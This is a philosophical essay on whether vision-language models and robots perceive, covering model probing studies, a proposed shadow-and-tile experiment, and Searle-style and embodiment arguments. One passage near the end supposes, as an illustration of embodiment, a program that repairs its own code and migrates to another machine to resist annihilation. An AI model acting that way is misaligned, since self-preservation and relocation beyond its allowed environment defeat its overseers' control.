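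The same ambiguity arises when someone gives a model a photograph of a tree. If the model perceives anything, it could be the file, the picture or the tree.

The file is the least plausible candidate for what the model perceives. We can save the same photograph in two formats, and the model will normally give the same answer to both, even though the files contain quite different strings of numbers. If the model tracked features of the file, its answers should change with the format. The software also usually decodes the file before the model receives anything.

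There is a stronger case that the model perceives the picture, because it can describe a picture as blurred or badly cropped. But a person who looks at a photograph of a tree recognises the tree and also sees a flat, rectangular print, which she can tilt or notice a scratch on. For the model, the picture isn't an object among others. It has no edges beyond which other things lie, and it isn't near or far. A good model may identify a poster of a tree in a photograph of a room, so it can distinguish a picture from a scene when both are inside the image. But it has no similar way to see the whole image as a flat object in front of it.

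One can argue that the model perceives the tree itself. Grice's man saw a pillar in a mirror, and a photograph is like a mirror in that a different tree would have produced a different image. Lewis's condition supports this if the model has something that counts as a visual experience. The age of the photograph isn't a decisive objection, because we see stars by light that left them long ago. A better objection is that the photograph doesn't show where the tree is in relation to the model. The model may describe the tree as close to the camera, but the camera isn't part of the model and may have been in another country. Matthen requires a perceiver to place things in a space that includes its own body, so by his standard the model doesn't perceive the tree.

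A further difficulty is that many test pictures show scenes that never existed. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues made their metal objects with a computer program, and Min and colleagues made their tunnel the same way. A model that correctly matches two of the metal objects can't be perceiving metal, because there isn't any. At most, it represents what the picture shows. The same was true of the people in these experiments, except that they also saw a screen.

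The tests are still useful. A flight simulator can test whether a pilot can judge a landing, even though it shows no real runway. Similarly, a model's answers about pictures can show that it has an ability it could use to perceive real things if connected to a camera. It seems best to say that a model given a photograph represents a scene if it passes the right tests, and to reserve "perceives the tree" for a system that the tree is affecting now.

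### Correct inside, wrong in words

A model can also fail a test because it doesn't report what it has registered. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of two dotted surfaces that met at an angle, like an open book. The only cue to the slope was that the dots got smaller and narrower as each surface sloped away. When asked for the angle, the models mostly repeated a few round numbers, such as 0 or 45 degrees, whatever the true slope was. They did no better than chance at saying whether the fold pointed towards the viewer or away.

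Much of the models' difficulty in judging the slope seems to lie in turning visual information into words. Zhang and colleagues examined the image-processing part of four models and found activity that corresponded closely to the geometry. They also trained one small model on labelled examples, which reduced its average error from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees. It then judged the direction of the fold correctly 96.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for people in an earlier experiment. The activity found before training is the better evidence, because training might have taught the model something new.

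If a program can be trained to read the slope from a model's internal activity, that shows the slope is recoverable there, but not that the model uses it. The picture itself also contains this information, which is why a network can extract it. To learn whether an internal state affects the model's answer, an experimenter has to change that state and see what happens to the answer.

*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) describes work by Kang and colleagues, who identified patterns of activity in models that link words to places in a picture and found that changing these patterns could reverse a model's answer about where something was. The paper adds that most such work still concerns positions in the flat image, which leaves open whether models use a representation of the scene in depth. Min and colleagues found a reason to doubt that they do. They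 compared models' internal activity before and after swapping two objects in a question, and in most models the change for "farther" partly resembled the change for "higher".

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from descriptions, has internal states that correspond to the relative depth of things in the picture it is making. Changing those states changes the picture, so they appear to play a causal role in producing it. But the system is receiving no input from a sensor, and there is no scene for it to perceive. An internal state that represents depth and affects the output may therefore be part of perceiving, but it isn't enough.

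Negative results need careful interpretation too. If an experimenter changes one layer and the model's answer stays the same, the relevant information may also be elsewhere in the network. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) altered activity related to different concepts and found that models store particular entities in fairly definite places but spread abstract concepts throughout the network.

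### Two tiles and a shadow

A better experiment on lightness would combine these methods. Suppose an experimenter gives the model pictures of a room where a post blocks some of the light from a lamp. The lit part of the room receives 1,000 units of light and the shaded part 250. Tile A is in the light and has a reflectance of 0.2, so it sends 200 units to the camera. Tile B is in the shade, and its reflectance *R* varies from 0.1 to 0.9 across the pictures, so it sends 250*R* units.

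The question has to be about the scene, so the experimenter asks which tile would look paler if both were in the same light. The experimenter then measures the value of *R* at which the model switches from choosing A to choosing B. A system that represents the surfaces should switch when *R* passes 0.2, because B is then the paler tile. A system that tracks the light from each tile should switch only at 0.8, where B sends as much light as A, 200 units.

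A third possibility is that the system compares each tile with its immediate background. If the wall behind both tiles has a reflectance of 0.4, tile A sends half as much light as the wall around it, and so does tile B when *R* is 0.2. This system would switch at the same point as one that represents the surfaces. But if the experimenter puts a paler panel, with a reflectance of 0.8, behind tile B, then B sends half as much light as its background when *R* is 0.4. The system that compares tiles with their backgrounds would now switch at 0.4, while one that represents the surfaces would still switch at 0.2.

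Finally, a model may have learned from the checker shadow that the shaded thing is always paler than it seems, and so choose B every time. It would then be wrong whenever *R* is below 0.2 and would have no switching point.

| What determines the answer | Switch with the same wall behind both tiles | Switch with a paler panel behind B |
|---|---|---|
| Reflectance of the tiles | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Light from the tiles | 0.8 | 0.8 |
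| Contrast with the background | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A rule to choose the shaded tile | never | never |

People should do the same trials. They would probably not switch at exactly 0.2, because a pale background tends to make a grey tile look darker. An error of similar size would not by itself mean the model had failed.

The next set of pictures keeps the light from both tiles the same and changes what is in the room. In the first picture, tile B has a reflectance of 0.8 and is in the post's shadow, so it sends 200 units, and the wall around it sends 100. In the second, the post's shadow falls elsewhere, and tile B has a reflectance of 0.2 and is in full light. It is on a dark stripe painted on the wall with a reflectance of 0.1, so the tile again sends 200 units and its background 100. Tile A and its background are unchanged. A system that represents the surfaces should rate B as paler than A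 in the first picture and equal to A in the second. A system that uses only the light from the tiles, or their contrast with their backgrounds, should give the same answer for both pictures.

The model could still tell the pictures apart by the edge of the dark area, since shadows usually have blurred edges and painted stripes have sharp ones. A further set of pictures should reverse this, using a very small lamp to cast sharp shadows and stripes painted with blurred edges. The positions of the lamp and the post would then be the only reliable guide. Using odd shapes and coloured light would make it less likely that the model had met similar scenes in training, and the experimenter could rule this out by training a model on pictures that contain no such scenes. The two pictures would still have to differ in some way, because no system, including a person, could tell identical pictures apart.

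To guard against problems with reporting, the test should use more than one kind of response. Besides identifying the paler tile, the model could choose a matching sample from a row of greys in even light. It should also identify which tile is brighter *in the picture*. A system that can distinguish a surface's shade from the light falling on it should get the questions about both the surface and the picture right, but one that has only learned to correct for shadows may not.

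The last step is to examine the model's internal states. *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (2020) observes that engineers usually care only whether a program estimates the lighting accurately, and don't investigate how it represents the lighting. The experimenter would look for a state that follows the reflectance of tile B whether the tile is lit or shaded. In a picture where B's reflectance is 0.1, she would change that state to the value it normally has when the reflectance is 0.6. If the state is an estimate of the surface and drives the answers, the model should now output "B" when asked which tile is paler and match B to a paler sample, while its answer about brightness in the picture stays the same. If the change has only made the model more likely to output "B", it will also output "B" when she asks which tile is darker.

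A model that passed all these tests would have a state that depends on the surface, even under unfamiliar changes in the light, and that affects several different answers in the right way. That would be much better evidence of perception than the correct answer about the bridge. Burge could still ask, as he could with the rangefinder, whether we need to call the state accurate or inaccurate to explain how it works. But the experiment would rule out that the model was responding only to the light from each tile or recalling a well-known trick.

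### Letting the system move the camera

In all these studies, someone else chose what the model would see. Watanabe's models got one picture with each question and no tools. Some of Sun and colleagues' items were videos, but the models could not control the camera. A robot with real tiles would avoid the problem that nothing in the picture exists, and it could find out what a single view leaves uncertain.

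Suppose the robot detects a tile on a dark part of the wall, sending 200 units of light, and can't tell whether the dark part is a shadow or paint. It could move the tile into an area it has identified as fully lit. If the tile has a reflectance of 0.8 and was in the shade, it will then send 800 units. If it has a reflectance of 0.2 and was already in full light, it will still send 200. The experimenter should ask the robot for its prediction before it moves the tile, because afterwards it could simply report the result. She should also check whether the robot moves the tile unprompted when it is unsure, and whether it later fetches the paler of two tiles when the paler one is in the shade and sends less light.

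We could then compare three conditions. In the first, the robot sees still pictures. In the second, it controls the camera and the tile itself. In the third, it receives the full camera recording from another robot that had this control. The third condition works like the carousel in the kitten experiment, because two systems get the same visual input but only one of them can act. The recording should include the other robot's movement commands, so that the passive robot also has information about where the camera was pointing.

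If the passive robot judges the tiles as well as the active one did, control of the camera matters only as a source of evidence. That would support Briscoe's explanation of why people who feel pictures on their skin do better when they move the camera themselves. If the passive robot does worse with the same information, his explanation would be harder to apply. That result still wouldn't show that the passive robot fails to perceive the tiles, because the active robot might have learned more from choosing its own views.

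## Arguments that a computer with sensors never perceives

Some philosophers think that no result of the tile experiment would show that either robot perceives the tiles. On their view, a robot's computer works only on symbols or numbers, and connecting it to a camera just gives it more of them.

### A person inside the robot

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which characters to hand out in response to the ones that come in, recognising them only by their shapes. If the rules were good enough, people outside would think a native speaker was answering them, but he wouldn't understand a word. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

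Some critics reply that the computer should be inside a robot, with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with. Searle answers this "robot reply" by imagining himself in the computer's place. Without his knowing, some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs. He is still only matching symbols by their shapes and, as he says of the man in a later version of the example, doesn't "see what comes into the robot's eyes".

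In the tile experiment, the man might receive the number 200 for a tile, 100 for the wall around it and thousands more numbers for the rest of the picture. He would follow the rules through a very long calculation, and the robot's arm would then pick up the right tile, but he would not know that there was a tile.

Searle is mainly interested in understanding, but he also includes perception among the things that brains can produce and programs alone can't. Applied to seeing, his argument is roughly this:

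1. Whatever program the robot's computer runs, a person could carry it out by following rules, using the same symbols from the camera and sending the same symbols to the motors.
2. Carrying out the program would not make that person see what is in front of the camera.
3. The computer has nothing relevant that the person lacks, so it doesn't see either.
4. Nothing else in the robot sees, and neither does the robot as a whole.
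5. So there is no seeing in the robot.

One might doubt the second premise, because the man could notice that a certain output always makes the incoming numbers shift, and guess that he is turning a camera. O'Regan and Noë's engineers made sense of their scrambled controls this way. But he would discover this through his own curiosity, and he could carry out the program just as well without knowing it.

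Searle agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would reasonably credit it with mental states as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would take this back once we learned that a program fully explained its behaviour. We continue to credit dogs and monkeys with mental states, partly because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

### From heat to numbers

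In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a newer argument that starts from how sensors work. He divides what a robot does into three steps. First, sensors turn physical forces into voltages, which a converter turns into numbers. Next, a program calculates other numbers from these. Finally, motors turn the results back into physical force. The robot's controller works entirely within the second step. Lerchner uses the term "transduction fallacy" for the assumption that manipulating these numbers could produce a subject that has experiences.

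Suppose a temperature sensor outputs 10 millivolts per degree Celsius, so it outputs 0.18 volts in a room at 18°C. If the converter divides a range of 5 volts into 1,024 equal steps, the controller receives the number 36. It would receive the same number at any temperature from about 17.6 to 18.1°C, and it would process a 36 from a pressure gauge in the same way.

Lerchner thinks the circuit has settled into a stable state, which is ordinary physics, but that someone has also decided to treat a range of slightly different voltages as one symbol. He calls whoever decides this the mapmaker, and he argues that only a being with experiences could do it. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody or for share prices, and nothing in the circuit makes either interpretation the right one. He concludes that computation can't produce experience, because it needs a mapmaker who already has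 experiences.

People have to decide what the voltages stand for in order to read them, but it doesn't follow that the process needs anyone to assign those meanings. A thermostat built this way would keep heating the room after everyone had forgotten what its numbers meant.

He also argues that if running a program gave a robot experiences, the chip would have to be conscious because of its material, whatever program it ran. This seems wrong, because a program in a computer is a physical arrangement, such as a pattern of charges in memory, and a different program produces a different sequence of voltages. A brain is made of the same material in dreamless sleep as when it is awake, but different things happen in it. Experience could similarly depend on what physically happens in a chip and not just on what the chip is made of.

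Lerchner agrees that sensors and motors connect a robot's symbols to things outside it, so that the symbols can refer to those things. He denies only that this gives the robot experiences. His concession may be the part of the argument that matters most for perception, because someone who thinks that people with blindsight perceive without consciousness could accept his conclusion and still say that a robot perceives the tiles.

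In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes three elements of sensing: input from the outside world, rich sensory experience, and a picture-like kind of representation. For his argument, he counts any one of them as sensing. He also mentions that one could deny senses to pure language models but grant them to models that process images and sound and control a body. Under his broad definition, a vision-language model connected to a camera has a sense, and presumably so does a thermostat. Lerchner can accept that both receive input, because he denies only that they have experience.

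### Signals and symbols

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, see Lerchner's argument as a sharper form of Searle's answer to the robot reply. They add the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's distinction between signals and symbols. A signal is part of the physical world and produces a definite response in a system set up for it, as 5 volts does in a circuit. A symbol has a meaning, and Cassirer thought that no combination of signals, however complicated, adds up to a symbol. Bishop and Nasuto say that a robot's controller handles only signals, and that the robot is therefore as sealed off from the world as the man in the Chinese room.

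One of their examples is a simple electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Only the people using the gate can settle which it computes.

But suppose the gate controls a robot's brakes, and each of its two inputs rises to 5 volts when its own sensor detects a wall. The robot then brakes when both sensors detect a wall, however we label the voltages. If a state gets its content from its causes and its function, as Millikan and Neander think, the labels make no difference to that content. Bishop and Nasuto nearly allow this. They accept that natural selection can give a mechanism a function without anyone interpreting it. They insist only that calling the mechanism a *computation*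 requires an interpreter, but a theory of perception based on function doesn't need to call it a computation.

It is also hard to see how transduction "severs the connection between computation and the physical world", as Bishop and Nasuto write, because the signals in a robot's controller are physical states that change when its surroundings do. If the room gets colder, the number 36 becomes 35. The conversion loses some detail, such as the difference between 17.7 and 18 degrees, but that does not break the connection.

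### Brains don't receive light either

A robot's controller works only on what its sensors send it, but this doesn't show that the robot can't perceive. Eyes are transducers too, and a person's brain works only on what the sense organs send it, yet a person looking at a tree does perceive it.

Searle discusses a similar objection, that a computer would understand Chinese if its program copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, since otherwise we would have to deny that the speaker understands. He answers by imagining a man who operates a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the brain. The man turns the right taps and the right answers come out, but neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the program copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a computer simulation of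 photosynthesis makes no sugar. He says it is an empirical question whether other materials could have this power, but he doesn't explain what the power consists in.

Lerchner says that nobody has to assign the symbols in an organism, because its metabolism determines which differences in its surroundings count. Bishop and Nasuto add that a neuron's ability to fire depends on how much energy the cell has at that moment, whereas the states of an ordinary computer depend only on its program and its input.

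Defenders of these arguments can all name a difference between a brain and a chip, but transduction happens in both. They are really claiming that only certain physical systems can do anything mental with the converted signals, and they would need to show this even if no sensor produced numbers.

Searle and Lerchner's best attempt to show this is the comparison with photosynthesis. They agree with *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* that there is nothing magical about brains, and both allow that an artificial system with the right physical make-up could have a mind, so making that point isn't enough to answer them. A better reply is that some simulations do the thing they simulate. A program that simulates a person doing sums really gets the sums right. If perceiving is finding out how things are and being able to use the result, then a robot that fetches the paler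 tile from the shade has done that and not merely simulated it. If perceiving is essentially an experience, the comparison with photosynthesis is fairer, but then the argument rests on a view about consciousness.

### The robot and its processor

The robot might see even if the man inside it doesn't. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy distinguishes the man from the process he carries out. He says everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but that the process does, provided certain other conditions for understanding hold. This reply seems even more natural for perception. No single cell in a person's brain sees the tree, and if perception must belong to the individual, as Burge requires, we would expect that a robot's processor doesn't see it either.

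When critics made this point about the original room, Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and do every calculation in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The answer works less well for the robot, because its camera and motors would still be outside him. We could connect the camera to his nerves, but then he might come to see with it, like someone with Lewis's prosthetic eye.

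Searle also objects that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand, since one can describe its workings as a program too. This is a good objection to anyone who requires nothing more, but a stomach has no perceptual constancies, so it would fail the tests that the robot might pass. Pointing to the whole system removes Searle's reason for saying that it can't perceive, though he is still right that this doesn't prove that it does.

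### More than a causal connection

The simplest form of the robot reply is that a symbol comes to stand for tiles when tiles cause it. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, sympathizes with the general idea but thinks Searle's answer to the robot reply is correct. A camera's output would be "just more Chinese" to a system that had only that output. But infants learn to see, so something must allow a system to get from signals to objects.

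Müller compares the problem to that of astronomers who pick up a television broadcast from another planet. They might recognise a pattern in it, but to decode it they would have to know that it was a series of pictures and roughly what the pictures were like. He argues that human vision has the equivalent of this knowledge built in, as a mechanism rather than a set of beliefs. The mechanism, for example, joins neighbouring elements and treats objects as continuing smoothly. It picks out objects before a child has a concept of any of them, so he calls its content nonconceptual.

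An engineer could build such a mechanism into a robot, or the robot could acquire one in training. Müller also suggests, without arguing for it in any detail, that a perceiver needs an innate awareness of which sense an input comes from and an innate will to learn about an outside world. The awareness seems easy to provide, at least if it only means that the system keeps track of where its inputs come from. A robot can have the will to learn if that means a tendency to explore and to correct wrong predictions, but if it means *wanting* to find things out, the robot needs wants, which some philosophers think only living things have.

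### Having something at stake

Windridge and Thill (2018) also think that using a body as a source and destination of data is not enough. Bishop and Nasuto say that life, or something very like it, is missing. A living cell constantly makes and replaces its own parts, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called "autopoiesis". Engineers, by contrast, make a robot's parts and put them together. Bishop and Nasuto call such machines "tin-can robots" and say that they have no interest in continuing to exist. They write mainly about consciousness and understanding, but one could make the same demand of perceivers.

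The best reason for doing so is that things matter to a living creature. A berry is food for a hungry bird whether or not anybody says so, and a bird that keeps mistaking stones for berries will starve. If the robot fetches the wrong tile, the experimenter may be disappointed, but nothing has gone wrong for the robot. Earlier we found it hard to say why a rangefinder's errors should be errors by its own standards and not just its designer's. An organism's needs would give it standards of its own.

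Bishop and Nasuto don't think living tissue is enough by itself. Nasuto and colleagues built a small robot controlled by rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back, but the robot showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto attribute this to the neurons no longer being part of a whole animal that maintains itself. They may be right, but a small culture of neurons also lacks nearly all the structure of a brain, so we wouldn't expect much agency or understanding from it anyway.

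Plants and bacteria also maintain themselves, and sugar matters to a bacterium that swims towards it. If self-maintenance were enough for perceiving, both would perceive, as would the cells in a person's liver. Bishop and Nasuto might accept some of this, since they treat normativity as built into life and cite research on learning in *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism. But a plant maintains itself even while the sun merely warms it, so we would still need to know which of its responses were perceptions.

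A defender can say instead that self-maintenance is necessary for perceiving but not sufficient. Then some other condition, such as constancy, has to separate the bird from the plant, and it is fair to ask what self-maintenance adds. Whether a creature perceives something seems fairly independent of whether it matters to the creature. Radiation can kill a person who cannot sense it, and she can see a faint star that will never affect her survival. The defender can answer that she could see nothing if she weren't the kind of thing that has needs. Every perceiver we know of has needs, but so far they have all been animals.

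### What an artificial system would have to do

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low does a little to keep itself going, but Bishop and Nasuto would require far more. In what they call strong embodiment, the system's own activity has to produce and sustain its materials, control processes and physical structure. A robot that ordered and fitted spare parts would still depend on a factory. One that made its own sensors and circuits from things it found would come closer, but nobody has built anything like that.

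*Glamour muscles* (2023) instead treats embodiment as a continual negotiation of a body's function, design and integrity, which includes actively resisting annihilation. On this view, a computer program that can't move through space might be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. For example, a program might qualify if it repaired damage to its own code and moved to another machine when its own was failing. Bishop and Nasuto would presumably reject this example, because people would still be making the machines.

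Suppose engineers built a robot that had to find its own power and materials, with the same camera and controller as an ordinary robot that runs from a wall socket. Both robots pass all the tests with the tiles. If perceiving requires self-maintenance, only the first robot perceives the tiles, although both find out the same things about them in the same way. It seems more natural to say that the tiles could matter to the first robot, perhaps because it needs them for repairs, but that this doesn't affect whether it sees them.
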